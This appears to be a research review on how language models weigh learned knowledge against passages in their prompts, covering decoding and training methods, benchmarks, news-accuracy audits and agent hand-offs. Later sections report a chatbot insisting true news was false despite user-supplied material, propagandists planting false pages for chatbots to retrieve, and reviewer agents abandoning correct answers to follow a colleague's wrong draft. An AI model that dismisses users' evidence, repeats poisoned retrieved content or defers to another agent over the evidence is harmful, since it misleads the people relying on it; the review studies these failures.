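Wang and colleagues also tested whether models could find a sentence hidden in a long irrelevant text. Most of the eight instruction-tuned models did worse than their base versions, but much of the loss disappeared when the researchers removed the markers that separate the user's text from the assistant's. Llama-2-13B-Chat, for example, recovered 92.1% of the key words with the markers and 95.8% without them. The models could therefore still read the text, but had apparently learned to give less weight to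 text marked as the user's. The hidden sentence contradicted nothing the models knew, so this test measures how well they read a prompt more than how they choose between the prompt and what they have learned.

Lee, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *Instruction Tuning with and without Context*, fine-tuned three base models of 7 or 8 billion parameters on 29,000 examples, once with relevant documents attached and once without. On questions whose passages contained swapped answers, training with documents raised accuracy from 54.1% to 75.1% for Llama 2, from 60.7% to 72.3% for Llama 3.1 and from 58.2% to 71.0% for Qwen 2.5.

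The same training made the models worse at answering questions without documents. To find out why, the researchers trained models on false answers. Models trained without documents memorised more of the false answers and lost more of their earlier knowledge than models trained with documents. A document in the prompt makes the answer easy to predict, so training does less to make the model memorise it. An even mix of examples with and without documents produced the most balanced single model.

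Uzunoglu, Van Durme and Khashabi (2026), in *Information Abundance Paradox*, found the same trade-off in Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. They fine-tuned the models on exam questions, each with eight documents, and varied how many of these came from the question's field. Training with more relevant documents made the models more accurate when the test documents were right, but less accurate when there were no documents and easier to mislead with false ones.

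This seems to conflict with the earlier finding that a model learns to ignore the prompt when it is trained on contexts it doesn't need. The explanation may be that a model learns to use the prompt mainly from relevant documents that supply answers it doesn't already know.

### Strengthening what is already there

Training on conflicts can move the balance much further than general instruction tuning. Longpre's reader models had already learned to follow passages with swapped answers in 2021. In *Context-Grounding Gains Are Mediated by Pre-existing Machinery*, Gupta and Gupta (2026) compared nine ways of continuing to train one model, the chat version of Qwen2.5-1.5B. Counting only answers that matched either the stored or the stated one, they measured the share that matched the stated one, which is 100% minus the memorization ratio. Before this training, the share was 55.8% on 1,089 facts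 the model knew.

| Further training | Share of stated answers |
|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning, five versions | 56.3% to 59.5% |
| Imitating sample replies, no conflicts | 58.3% |
| Imitating sample replies, mostly conflicts | 62.0% |
| Learning from pairs of better and worse replies to conflicts | 64.6% |

The model that learned from pairs rose from 58.6% to 96.4% on test questions like those it had trained on. Reinforcement learning improved what it rewarded, which in most versions was answering ordinary questions correctly, but it hardly changed how the model handled conflicts. Even the version that rewarded the passage's false answer reached only 56.6%. The methods used different amounts and kinds of training data, so the table isn't a ranking of the methods themselves. Gupta and Gupta cite other work in which reinforcement learning helped when the reward directly targeted the use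 of evidence.

Their main finding is that the successful methods mostly strengthened something already present. Of the eight attention heads that mattered most in conflicts, seven or eight were the same in the starting model and the trained models they checked. Before any of the training, they estimated an internal direction for following the context. Adding it to the starting model reproduced 35% of the gain from learning with pairs, without serious side effects. Subtracting it from the trained model lowered context-following by 27.6 points more than subtracting a random direction of the same size, though the model also more often gave neither the context's answer nor the learned one. The starting model had already been through instruction tuning, so the experiment can't show whether this mechanism came from pretraining or instruction tuning.

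### From small models to frontier systems

The small models show that ordinary text prediction is enough to produce a model that relies on its memory for common facts and on the prompt for rare ones. But we can't tell from these models how strong this tendency is in a commercial model, because the researchers chose every fact, error and frequency in the biographies.

Kim and colleagues warn that removing duplicates and balancing the training data too aggressively could damage both skills. They may be right about balancing, which would make rare facts less rare. But developers mostly remove duplicates by deleting copies of whole documents, which doesn't remove the repetition inside each document. Kim and colleagues didn't test whether data cleaning in practice reduces that repetition or the small contradictions that go with it.

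The findings on context-parametric inversion are harder to extend to current frontier models. Researchers observed it in models from 2023, which they fine-tuned on public datasets that are small by today's standards. Frontier developers train in several stages and don't publish their data, so outsiders can't count how many training examples require the context. A larger model has learned more facts and would need the context for fewer examples, which should make the decline worse, but developers can also write examples about invented or private facts that no model could have learned beforehand.

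It is unclear whether reliance on context peaked and then declined during the training of current commercial models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5 nearly always followed a single contradicting sentence in Jeripity Venkata's test, so any decline left them far more likely to follow the prompt than Llama2-7B was. Their reliance on context may also have peaked higher, or never declined. Their developers could find out by running a conflict test at regular intervals during post-training, as Goyal and colleagues did. Standard tests might not reveal a decline, because in that study scores on them kept improving while reliance on context fell.

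## Methods that shift the balance, and what they cost

Developers can change how far a model relies on its prompt without retraining it, by rewording the prompt, editing attention heads or changing how the model picks each word. We need two scores to judge any of these methods or a new way of training. *From Context-Aware to Conflict-Aware* (Jiang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) calls them correction and resistance. Correction is the share of questions a model gets right when its stored answer is wrong and the passage in the prompt is right. Resistance is the share it gets right when its stored answer is right and the passage is wrong.

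A method can easily raise a model's score for following passages by making it copy every one, or its score for resisting them by making it ignore every one. Many papers report only one of these scores. For example, Zhou and colleagues counted their opinion-style prompts as a success whenever the model answered with the name that had been swapped into the passage.

### Context-aware decoding

Shi, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Trusting Your Evidence*, proposed calculating the probability of each possible next word twice, with and without the passage in the prompt, and boosting the words that the passage made more likely:

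new probability ∝ P(with passage) × [P(with passage) ÷ P(without passage)]^α

The sign ∝ means the results are rescaled to add up to 1. The number α sets the strength, and α = 0 gives ordinary decoding. Shi and colleagues used α = 1 for knowledge conflicts.

In one example, a document lists Argentina's football World Cup wins as 1978, 1986 and 2022, but a LLaMA model with older knowledge still answers that Argentina has won twice. Suppose only three words are possible, with α = 1 and the following probabilities.

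| Next word | Without the document | With the document | Column 3 squared ÷ column 2 | After rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| two | 80% | 50% | 0.31 | 18% |
| three | 15% | 45% | 1.35 | 79% |
| four | 5% | 5% | 0.05 | 3% |

The document tripled the probability of "three", but "two" was still ahead. Context-aware decoding finishes the job and the model writes "three".

A newer model might know the right number but be given a document that falsely says four. Without the document, the model gives "three" a probability of 80% and the other two words 10% each. With it, "three" falls to 55%, "four" rises to 40% and "two" falls to 5%. Ordinary decoding would still write "three". Context-aware decoding raises "four" to about 80%, because the formula boosts whatever the document made more likely, whether or not it is true.

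Shi and colleagues didn't measure how much their method weakens a model's resistance to false passages. The method raised the score of a 30-billion-parameter LLaMA model from 9.6% to 37.7% on passages with swapped answers, and from 25.8% to 50.6% on the memo trap. Swapped passages are false, so the gain on them is also a loss of resistance wherever the model had stored the right answer. The gains were smaller for FLAN-T5, which was already instruction-tuned. Its 11-billion-parameter version rose from 73.0% to 77.1% on swapped passages and fell from 85.5% to 82.5% on unaltered ones.

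### From memory to passage on one scale

Jiang and colleagues put context-aware decoding and its successors on a single scale:

new probability ∝ P(without passage)^(1 − τ) × P(with passage)^τ

At τ = 0 the model answers from memory alone, and at τ = 1 it decodes as usual with the passage in its prompt. Values in between mix the two. Context-aware decoding with α = 1 corresponds to τ = 2, which gives the passage more influence than usual by penalising words the model would favour without it.

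Their benchmark, TriState-Bench, has 6,471 facts about people, places and scientific terms. The researchers asked each model about each fact in three wordings without a passage, and kept the fact only if the model was right every time or wrong every time. Then they added a passage that gave either the right or a wrong answer. Besides correction and resistance, they measured agreement, where memory and passage are both right and the model only has to keep its correct answer. Each score comes from 400 questions. The table shows the results for Llama3-8B, a base model from 2024.

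| Setting | Correction | Resistance | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| No passage (τ = 0) | 2.0% | 91.5% | 91.0% |
| τ = 0.25 | 10.5% | 71.0% | 92.5% |
| τ = 0.5 | 40.8% | 42.5% | 89.3% |
| τ = 0.75 | 70.5% | 17.8% | 81.8% |
| Ordinary decoding (τ = 1) | 59.5% | 4.5% | 64.8% |
| Context-aware decoding (τ = 2) | 21.8% | 0.8% | 21.3% |

As τ rises from 0 to 0.75, the model's correction increases about as fast as its resistance falls. Above τ = 1, almost no resistance remains.

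Context-aware decoding also had low correction, although it is designed for correction. Much of the drop comes from how the model wrote its answers. The scoring requires an exact match, and boosting the passage's influence also boosts any tendency to keep writing or to stop early. Asked which country has the most pyramids, Llama3-8B wrote "Sudan" at τ = 0.75, but at τ = 2 it copied a whole sentence about Sudan's pyramids. Qwen2.5-7B cut "Alexander Fleming" to "Alexander", and Mistral-7B sometimes wrote rows of underscores. These are faults in a system meant to give short answers, but they don't show that the model answered from memory.

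Accuracy can also fall when the prompt doesn't contradict what the model has learned. *Mitigating Context-Memory Conflicts in LLMs through Dynamic Cognitive Reconciliation Decoding* (2026) found that context-aware decoding was on average 8.1% less accurate than ordinary decoding when conflicts were rare.

### Deciding word by word

Later methods vary the strength of the boost. AdaCAD sets α for each word according to how much the two sets of probabilities differ, so it has little effect where passage and memory agree. COIECD identifies conflicting words and treats them differently from the rest, and CoCoA combines three signals of conflict. When these methods detect a conflict, they favour the passage. Jiang and colleagues tested all three on four base models and found that none had more than 3.3% resistance. CoCoA's published formula could favour memory, but they report that its released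 code favours the passage by default.

Jiang's method, Adaptive Regime Routing (ARR), can favor either the passage or what the model has learned. At each word, it compares the highest probability the model gives any word when it has the passage with the highest when it doesn't. If the model is more confident with the passage, ARR sets τ between 1 and 2, and otherwise between 0 and 1. The more the two sets of probabilities differ, the further τ moves from 1.

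| Model | Correction, ordinary | Correction, ARR | Resistance, ordinary | Resistance, ARR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B | 59.5% | 75.0% | 4.5% | 33.3% |
| Mistral-7B | 91.3% | 88.0% | 5.3% | 22.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 89.5% | 85.8% | 1.0% | 15.8% |
| Llama2-13B | 86.5% | 84.3% | 1.8% | 17.0% |
| Llama3-8B, instruction-tuned | 92.5% | 86.8% | 0.8% | 24.5% |
| Mistral-7B, instruction-tuned | 81.0% | 76.5% | 2.5% | 26.5% |
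| Llama2-13B, instruction-tuned | 77.0% | 59.2% | 0.5% | 11.0% |

According to the abstract, ARR raises resistance without sacrificing correction, but correction fell in six of these seven models. (The researchers also tested an instruction-tuned Qwen2.5, which answered in full sentences and so almost never produced an exact match.) Still, ARR does better than any fixed mixture. With Llama3-8B, a fixed τ of 0.5 gives 42.5% resistance and 40.8% correction, while ARR gives 33.3% resistance and 75.0% correction.

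Whether ARR helps overall depends on how often passages are wrong. The instruction-tuned Llama3-8B lost about 6 points of correction and gained about 24 of resistance. Leaving aside questions on which memory and passage agree, ARR is a net gain for this model if passages mislead it at least a quarter as often as they correct it. The instruction-tuned Llama2-13B lost 17.8 points and gained 10.5, so passages would have to mislead it at least 1.7 times as often as they correct it. Passages from a good search component would probably never mislead it that often.

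ARR is also limited because it relies on the model's confidence, and a confident answer can be wrong. In both Argentina examples, the model's highest probability was 80% without the document, against 50% and 55% with it, so ARR would favor memory both times. That protects the right answer from the false document, but it also keeps the older model's outdated answer of "two". A fluent false passage can also make a model very confident, which is probably why ARR's resistance never passed a third. The method needs the model's probabilities, so it can't run on commercial systems that return only text.

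### Scoring the conflict first

Another approach is to estimate whether there is a conflict and give the model that estimate. In *Seeing through the Conflict*, Ye, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained two small encoders, one to measure whether the question and passage are about the same thing and the other whether they are factually consistent. A third score estimates whether the model can answer the question by itself. Their system, TCR, turns the three scores into a few extra inputs placed before the prompt.

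The answerability score had the most influence on which source the model followed. When the score was below 0.3, the model replaced its stored answer with the passage's about 42% of the time, compared with about 4% when the score was above 0.7. This roughly matches Bayes' rule for equally reliable sources, provided that the model's estimate of its own knowledge is accurate. Adding 30% irrelevant material lowered accuracy by 7.2 points with TCR and by 18.4 points with ordinary prompting.

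The TCR paper appears to report both sides of the trade-off, but only one can be interpreted. On one question set, the rate at which Llama-3-8B filled gaps in its knowledge from the passage rose from 42.4% to 69.2%. The measure for misleading passages rose from 19.5 to 61.9. It is marked "lower is better", yet the researchers highlight the highest values as the best, and their abstract describes a fall of 29.3 points. Perhaps the label is backwards and the number measures resistance to misleading passages. Until someone corrects the discrepancy, TCR's resistance is unknown.

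### Training on answers grounded in a document

*Context-Informed Grounding Supervision* (a 2025 paper on a method called CINGS) reports the same scores on swapped passages as the later study by Lee, Yoon and colleagues, in which training with documents made models follow passages more and remember less. What it adds is an account of the training rule. Each example puts a relevant document directly before the answer, and training corrects the model only for its errors on the answer:

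loss = −sum over answer words of ln P(word | instruction, document, earlier words)

The method doesn't train the model to predict the document's own words. In a variant that did, the model kept more of its earlier knowledge but followed documents less closely. Predicting a text well means memorising some of it, so the choice of which words to train on partly determines the balance between earlier knowledge and the document.

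The researchers also replaced the training documents with ones that contradicted what the model had learned. Average accuracy on 11 question sets was 53.6% after this training, compared with 59.2% after training on the original documents and 49.1% after training on documents about invented facts. This suggests that the 2021 remedy of training reader models on swapped passages could also lower accuracy, although most of the 11 sets contain no deliberate conflict.

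CINGS reports only one side of the trade-off, because none of its tests counted repeating a false document as an error. The researchers suggest using a CINGS model when a document is available and an ordinary model when it isn't, which would recover the lost knowledge on questions without documents. This wouldn't help with a false document, because the system would use the model that relies more on documents.

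### When greater accuracy weakens faithfulness

Some methods instead try to make a model state what it has learned more accurately. Bi, Liu and colleagues (2024) tested whether these methods make models worse at using their prompts, in *Is Factuality Enhancement a Free Lunch For LLMs?* They measured accuracy with TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, and faithfulness to the prompt with examples that changed several facts at once. In one example, the prompt says that Stan Lee created the television show *WWE Velocity* and that the official language of the United States is German. The question is what the official language is in the country where the spouse of the show's creator is a citizen. The model has to recall Lee's wife and her nationality, then use the prompt to answer "German".

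| Method, on Llama2-7B-Chat | TruthfulQA score | Correct with changed facts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54.6% | 68.5% |
| ITI | 54.7% | 51.9% |
| DoLa | 60.8% | 52.3% |
| ICD | 69.1% | 50.1% |
| TruthX | 73.9% | 26.7% |

All four methods made the model less faithful. Bi and colleagues attribute this to overconfidence in stored knowledge, and found that the methods lowered the scores of words for the new facts and raised those for the old ones. ITI's results suggest there is another cause too, because it reduced faithfulness by 16.6 points while barely improving accuracy. The questions take several steps of reasoning, so a method that only disrupted the model's writing would also lower the faithfulness score.

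The prompts asked the model to use the changed facts, as a supposition does, so answering from memory was a mistake and neither column measures resistance to false information. A method like TruthX might protect a model against false documents, but this experiment doesn't test that.

These four methods edit the model's internal states or word probabilities without changing its parameters. Some evidence suggests that training can have a similar effect. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) removed safety examples from post-training and found that models became more faithful to source texts overall. Most of the improvement was on safety topics, and faithfulness on capability topics got slightly worse. Removing the examples also made the models substantially less aligned, so it is not a good remedy. The conflict here is partly between a text and what the model has learned to approve of, rather than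 between a text and a learned fact such as a country's capital.

Models can become easier to mislead as they get better at using context, even without any special method. *When Context Misleads* (2026) found that larger Qwen3 base models learned more from examples in the prompt but were less able to resist misleading ones. Gemini 3.5 Flash, a recent commercial model, scored only 13.56% on the paper's test.

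### Rewarding the right choice of source

Reinforcement learning could in principle teach a model to choose between its memory and the prompt, since the reward can depend on whether the final answer is true, regardless of source. *Resisting Contextual Interference in RAG via Parametric-Knowledge Reinforcement* (2025) presents one such method, Knowledgeable-R1. For each question, the model produces some answers from the question alone and some with a passage. The method then trains the model as if it had given the answers from memory with the passage in the prompt. If the memory answers were right and the passage's were wrong, the model becomes more likely to answer from memory when given such a passage. The method also reduces the penalty when a memory answer does worse, so that the model doesn't stop using its memory early in training.

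The table compares this with standard reinforcement learning on the same model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

| Questions | Training | Memory right, passage wrong | Memory wrong, passage right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several conflicting claims | Standard | 46.5% | 72.2% |
| Several conflicting claims | Knowledgeable-R1 | 79.6% | 69.1% |
| Single facts | Standard | 62.5% | 72.0% |
| Single facts | Knowledgeable-R1 | 66.0% | 73.1% |

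The first comparison had the best trade-off in any of these studies, a gain of 33 points in resistance and a loss of 3 in correction. The method made little difference on single facts. The researchers say it does not lower scores when passages are accurate, but Llama3.1-8B scored 73.8% on one set of accurate passages, versus 78.1% after standard reinforcement learning. They show that giving more weight to the passage during training closes such gaps and keeps most of the resistance.

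The models were trained and tested on questions from the same benchmark, and half of the training passages were false, so the models may have learned what that benchmark's false passages look like. Knowledgeable-R1 still beat standard training on false passages when only 1% of the training passages were bad. This shows that it doesn't depend on the proportion, but it doesn't show that it would recognise other kinds of falsehood. In the same comparison, CK-PLUG, a later decoding method from Bi's group meant to control how much a model relies on each source, did no better than ordinary prompting on false passages.

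Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026), in *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, offer a likely reason why standard reinforcement learning needs this help. They trained small models from scratch on text puzzles in which a key usually opens a chest. In a normal game the key works 80% of the time, but in a few games it never works and the player needs a hammer. If 5% of games are of this second kind, the probability p that the player is in one is 21% after one failure with the key and 57% after two. The hammer succeeds with probability p and the key with probability 0.8 × (1 − p), so the player should switch to the hammer once p passes about 44%, which happens after the second failure.

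Before reinforcement learning, the models hedged between the key and the hammer, as in their training games, and gave the hammer a probability of 22% after one failure and 56% after two. Reinforcement learning changed these probabilities to 10% and 77%. Both changes favoured the better choice, so it didn't simply entrench the habit of using the key. But when the training games showed the switch to the hammer in at most 1 of 232 such decisions, the models didn't learn it in any of 90 runs, and became even less likely to try the hammer.

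A run was more likely to learn the switch the more groups of attempts it had in which at least one attempt switched and won. A run with about 35 such groups had even odds of learning it. With four to eight times as much training, 15 of 20 runs learned a switch that none had learned before.

A chat model that follows nearly every passage is in a similar position. It so rarely keeps its stored answer when a passage is false that standard training has few successes to reward. Knowledgeable-R1 supplies more successes by inserting answers from the model's memory. The puzzles involve failed actions, though, and no one has run the same count on models reading documents.

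The choice of training examples also matters. *Rethinking Faithfulness in LLMs* (2026) trained models to answer when a passage was sufficient and to abstain when it wasn't. When the two kinds of passage came from different question sets, a model could learn to recognise the set. Trained this way, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answered 81.8% of one group of answerable questions correctly but was poor at abstaining.

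*Learning When to Trust via Selective Context Preference Optimization* (2026) avoids this shortcut with four versions of every question: one with no added text, and others with a misleading hint, a correct hint or an irrelevant remark. The correct and misleading hints match in style, type of source and confidence, so a model can tell them apart only by checking them against what it knows or can work out. This is good training for questions within the model's knowledge. On a question about something it has never learned, the model can't tell the two hints apart, and no training on such pairs could teach it which to believe.

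## Real documents and systems in use

Researchers wrote or altered most of the texts in the experiments so far. In everyday use, the text in a prompt is usually something a person wrote for another purpose, and it is often there to correct the model. Several studies have tested models on such text, and journalists have recorded how assistants handle it.

### Correcting a wrong answer with a real document

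Kortukov and colleagues object to swapped passages, so they tested models with the passage that belongs to each question. They first asked questions from six existing collections without a passage and kept only those that a model got wrong. They then asked these questions again with the passage, which always contained the right answer.

Models rarely kept their original wrong answer. On average, Llama2-7B kept it 1.6% of the time, Mixtral-8x7B 2.2% and GPT-3.5 3.5%. Llama2-7B gave the right answer 77.0% of the time and a different wrong answer 21.3% of the time. Models probably misread less often than the 21.3% suggests. When the researchers checked 100 such errors by Mixtral, about two-thirds were badly formatted answers, other correct answers, or answers marked wrong only because the dataset's own answer was wrong.

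The scoring method also affects the results. With exact-match scoring and no filter for answers compatible with the passage, Llama2-7B seemed to keep 7.3% of its wrong answers on Natural Questions instead of 1.4%. Some of those "wrong" answers were correct but written differently, such as "three" for "3", so the passage didn't contradict them.

These results don't show that models give up well-learned answers easily, because Kortukov and colleagues kept only questions that the model had got wrong, and many of its answers must have been guesses. Llama2-7B kept its answer most often on TriviaQA and SearchQA, the two collections where it had got the smallest share of questions wrong. Its wrong answers there may more often be well-learned mistakes.

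The document was also always right, which isn't guaranteed in a real search. *Don't Pick a Winner* cites earlier work in which about 70% of the passages from a commercial search engine lacked the answer. When the model's memory and the retrieved text conflicted, the model was right 47.4% of the time.

### When the wrong answer is also on the page

One question asks who the main performer was at "this year's" Super Bowl halftime show. The passage names Coldplay as the headliner and Beyoncé as a guest. The model answered "Beyoncé" both without the passage and with it.

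Depending on the collection, Llama2-7B's wrong answer appeared in 5% to 28% of all the passages, but in 32% to 88% of those that failed to change the model's answer. Kortukov and colleagues call this parametric bias. But a passage that mentions two possible answers, such as two performers, is also harder to read, even for someone with no prior belief. Real documents don't come in pairs that differ in only one detail, so comparing them can't separate these explanations.

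The researchers therefore edited the documents. Blanking out the start of the model's wrong answer in them reduced the rate at which Llama2-7B kept that answer on Natural Questions from 1.4% to 0.7%. The share of right answers didn't rise, so the model mostly switched to other mistakes. In the opposite test, they added the model's wrong answer after the passage, labelled "Unrelated text". The table shows the results for Llama2-7B.

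| Question collection | Questions with a wrong, conflicting answer | Kept it with the real passage | Kept it when the researchers added it to the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 54% | 1.4% | 12.5% |
| SQuAD | 67% | 0.4% | 12.0% |
| NewsQA | 82% | 0.8% | 7.6% |
| TriviaQA | 33% | 3.4% | 11.0% |
| SearchQA | 28% | 2.2% | 6.6% |
| HotpotQA | 69% | 1.3% | 7.3% |

A reader should ignore text labelled as unrelated, so the increase is a fault. The increase would be better evidence of a bias towards memory if another wrong answer in the same place had less effect. Fine-tuning Llama2-7B on the question collections weakened the effect but did not remove it, and worked examples in the prompt did not help.

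This problem is likely with facts that change, because pages about them often mention earlier answers. In 2024, when Joe Biden was president, Wikipedia's article on the US presidency contained "Donald Trump" seven times. The researchers checked this with FreshQA, a question set that its maintainers update weekly. For questions whose answers change, four models' stored answers appeared on the source page 23% to 33% of the time, and 44% to 62% of those answers were wrong. Multiplying the two figures for each model shows that the page contained a wrong stored answer for roughly 10% to 21% of these questions. Entity substitution can't reveal this bias, because it removes the stored answer from the passage.

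### Real claims and evidence from the web

Hagström, Marjanović and colleagues (2024), in *A Reality Check on Context Utilisation for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, tested whether the features that matter in synthetic tests also matter for text from the web. They collected 1,329 claims from fact-checking organisations and 5,490 passages about them, mostly through Google and Bing. Paid annotators marked whether each passage supported the claim, refuted it or was insufficient to do either. Pythia 6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B then judged the claims with and without the passages.

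About half of the automatically retrieved passages took no clear side or didn't contain enough to settle the claim, and synthetic tests leave such passages out. Conflicts with memory were also less common than in synthetic tests. Llama's verdict from memory contradicted 58% of the supporting passages, compared with 97% in CounterFact, a collection of one-sentence claims generated from templates. The paper's introduction describes such conflicts as rare in retrieved data, which doesn't fit the 58% figure, even though that figure covers only passages that clearly support a claim.

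The persuasion score described earlier doesn't show whether a passage moved the model in the right direction, so the researchers designed a measure that does, called ACU. For each verdict (true, false or undecided), it divides the change in probability by the largest change possible in that direction:

change = (with passage − without) ÷ (1 − without), if the probability rises

change = (with passage − without) ÷ without, if it falls

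ACU averages the three changes, reversing the sign for verdicts that the passage should make less likely. Suppose a passage refutes a claim, and the model's probabilities go from 50% true, 30% false and 20% undecided to 20%, 70% and 10%. The changes are −0.60, +0.57 and −0.50, so ACU is (0.60 + 0.57 + 0.50)/3, or about 0.56. A negative score means the model moved away from the verdict the passage supports.

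Negative scores were common for refuting passages in the synthetic collections but rare for real ones. Supporting passages had less influence when they were real. No single feature of the real passages predicted much. Overlap in wording between claim and passage was the best predictor for supporting passages in Xie's collection, but not for supporting passages from the web. References to outside sources hardly mattered in either, which matches what Wan and colleagues found by editing web pages.

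The type of source was a better predictor. Both models were more likely to follow refuting passages from fact-checking sites, which usually discuss the claim directly and often state a verdict. This is a correlation, and directness, length and date vary together in real text. The study shows that effect sizes from controlled experiments are a poor guide to what a model will do with a search result. It doesn't refute those experiments, because a feature can have a strong effect when researchers vary it alone and still predict little in ordinary pages.

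Augenstein describes a follow-up study that compared methods for steering how models use context, from prompts to changes in their internal states. No method was clearly best. Larger models used the context better on average, but a smaller model could outperform them with the method that suited it best.

### Contradictions within Wikipedia

Real sources also disagree with each other. *ConflictScore* (2026) cites a finding that 25% of open-domain questions turn up contradictory evidence even when the question is unambiguous, while *Don't Pick a Winner* cites a figure of 57.2% for contradicting web paragraphs. The gap probably reflects different questions and definitions of a contradiction. *DRAGged into Conflicts* (2025) sorts real search results by type of conflict and gives a correct answer only for some types, since two conflicting opinions may both deserve a mention.

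Hou, Pascale and colleagues (2024) built the 253 questions in *WikiContradict* from contradictions that Wikipedia editors had flagged. For example, three monks know the recipe for the liqueur Chartreuse according to one passage and two according to another. In 36% of cases the reader has to infer the contradiction, for instance by subtracting the deaths on the *Lusitania* from the number of people aboard.

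When given only one of the passages, five models answered from it correctly 83% to 98% of the time. When given both, they were supposed to report both answers without preferring either. The table shows how often human graders judged that they did so on 48 questions.

| Model | Both passages | Both passages and a prompt to consider contradictions |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 2.1% | 20.8% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 4.2% | 14.6% |
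| Llama-2-70B | 4.2% | 22.9% |
| Llama-3-70B | 10.4% | 43.8% |
| GPT-4 | 6.3% | 10.4% |

Most replies gave only one of the answers, as in Sun's multiple-choice tests. Hou and colleagues attribute GPT-4's small improvement to stubbornness, because it sometimes answered from memory when it had a single passage. The evidence is thin. On one set of single passages, GPT-4 scored 87.8% and two other models scored 92.7%, which looks like a difference of two questions out of 41.

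When asked directly whether the passages contradicted each other, GPT-4 found and explained the contradiction about 88% of the time. But when the researchers edited the passages to agree, it correctly said so in only 44% of cases and invented contradictions in the rest. So it seemed skilled at finding contradictions partly because it tended to report one whenever it was asked.

The grading is also stricter than a user might want. A model that gave both contradictory statements and explained which one it trusted would get only partial credit, even though at least one of the statements must be false. These models date from 2023 and 2024, so the scores are better evidence of how hard the task is than of how well current systems do it.

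### Assistants that reject true news

An assistant in use has to decide whether to search, and none of these studies tests that decision. In January 2026, hours after US forces captured the Venezuelan president Nicolás Maduro, an editor at *Wired* asked several assistants about it. ChatGPT replied, "That didn't happen." Perplexity answered that credible reporting didn't support the question's premise and that such claims probably came from misinformation. Claude and Google's assistant didn't make this mistake, according to the editor's account, which Marcus quotes in *Why ChatGPT can't be trusted with breaking news*.

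ChatGPT's training data ended in September 2024, and the user's question contradicted a fact that was well known at that time. Because office-holders change, the model should have relied less on its stored answer and checked it. If the news had been false, the same reply would have been a good example of resistance to misinformation.

Two days later, researchers at Columbia University's Tow Center asked ChatGPT the same question, and this time it searched the web and answered correctly. In CJR's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don't They?* (2026), they reason that OpenAI was unlikely to have retrained the model in two days, and they blame the automatic system that decides when to search. This is plausible, but they compared single replies, and more news was available by the second attempt. Perplexity's spokesperson told *Wired* that the question had been flagged as "likely fraud".

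A chatbot may reject news even when the user supplies it. *Arguing with a gaslighting chatbot* (2026), a post on the blog In That Howling Infinite, includes a conversation in which a chatbot denied that Zohran Mamdani was mayor of New York City, despite material the user had supplied, and later withdrew the denial. This is one person's transcript, and cases like it become known because they are striking. Nobody counts the times an assistant correctly accepts surprising news, so we can't tell from such incidents how often the failure occurs.

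Making models more suspicious would probably lead them to reject more genuine documents. *One Fabrication Is Enough* (2026) tested whether four models could identify fabricated news passages when shown one at a time. The models flagged 92% to 100% of the fabricated passages, but also 20% to 68% of the genuine ones, because they couldn't check events after their training. Pooled across the models, the rates were 97.9% and 45.7%. At those pooled rates, if one passage in a hundred were fabricated, about 98% of the flagged passages would be genuine.

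### Assistants that repeat false pages

Searching the web more often brings in false pages as well as true ones. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, tested ten chatbots on false claims about current news in August 2024 and again a year later. The Decoder reported that the share of replies repeating a false claim rose from 18% to 35%, while refusals fell from 31% to zero as the chatbots gained web search. If the remaining replies rejected the claim, the share of correct replies also rose, from 51% to 65%. Among replies that gave an answer, the false share rose less, from 26% to 35%.

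The timing suggests that search contributed, but the models also changed in other ways during that year. Euronews (2025) reports that some chatbots cited Russian disinformation as a source, which links at least some errors to retrieved pages. Propagandists also plant false material for chatbots to find, and Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) reports that this material has appeared in the answers of leading systems.

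In a later, more encouraging test, NPR and NewsGuard found that popular chatbots mostly rejected false narratives spread by foreign states (*We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda*, 2026). AI summaries at the top of search results did worse but still rejected most of them. The earlier test used different questions, so the two results don't show a trend. The British fact-checking charity Full Fact (2026) found that several models repeated false claims both before and after it had published articles about those claims. A published correction doesn't help if the assistant fails to find it or gives it too little weight.

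In a study by Forum AI, covered in Bloomberg's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026), researchers asked four chatbots more than 3,100 questions. Nearly 36% of the answers about elections contained a factual error. Audits like this one measure how often chatbots are wrong, but not whether an error came from the model's memory, a false page or a misreading of an accurate page. To find out, the auditors would need to record what each chatbot retrieved and ask the question again without that material.

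Accurate documents can also mislead a model. *The Corroboration Illusion* (2026) tested a system that forecasts events from news articles. Some of its forecasts were badly wrong when genuine coverage suggested the wrong outcome, such as reports of an apology letter from Ukraine's president to Donald Trump. The researchers suggest that the model treats any article on the topic as strong evidence.

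### Agents that give way to a colleague

Models increasingly read text written by other models. Gong, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Upstream Messages Override Correct Answers*, studied a simple hand-off in which one agent drafts an answer and a second agent reviews it. The reviewer also has its own evidence, such as the relevant passages or a database description. The conflict is therefore between the draft and the evidence, which are both in the context, and stored knowledge matters less.

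The tests covered 750 questions on reading and writing database queries, with five different models as reviewers. Each reviewer first saw the evidence without the draft, and a question counted as solvable if the reviewer answered it correctly in at least two of three attempts. When the draft, usually written by GPT-4o mini, was added, reviewers abandoned a correct answer in 297 of the 2,667 cases they could solve (11.1%). The rate was 32% in the worst combination of model and task.

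The 11.1% understates the effect of a wrong draft, because the 2,667 cases include many where the draft was right. GPT-4o mini was wrong on about 300 of the 750 questions, so the five reviewers saw about 1,500 wrong drafts in total. At least 250 of these, or about one in six, overturned a correct answer. The share must be higher among the questions that reviewers could solve.

In 77 of the 82 cases the researchers examined, the reviewer switched to the colleague's wrong answer. In all 11 combinations they tried, reversing a draft's conclusion while keeping its format and citations lowered accuracy if the conclusion had been right and raised it if it had been wrong.

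Several obvious remedies failed. Relabelling the draft as unverified tool output made no detectable difference, and neither did telling the reviewer to put the evidence first. Letting the reviewer answer before it saw the draft didn't help either, although Kumaran's Gemma model changed its answer less often when it could see its first choice. Step-by-step reasoning helped some models and hurt others. Reviewers often cited the right evidence in their written reasoning but still gave the colleague's answer.

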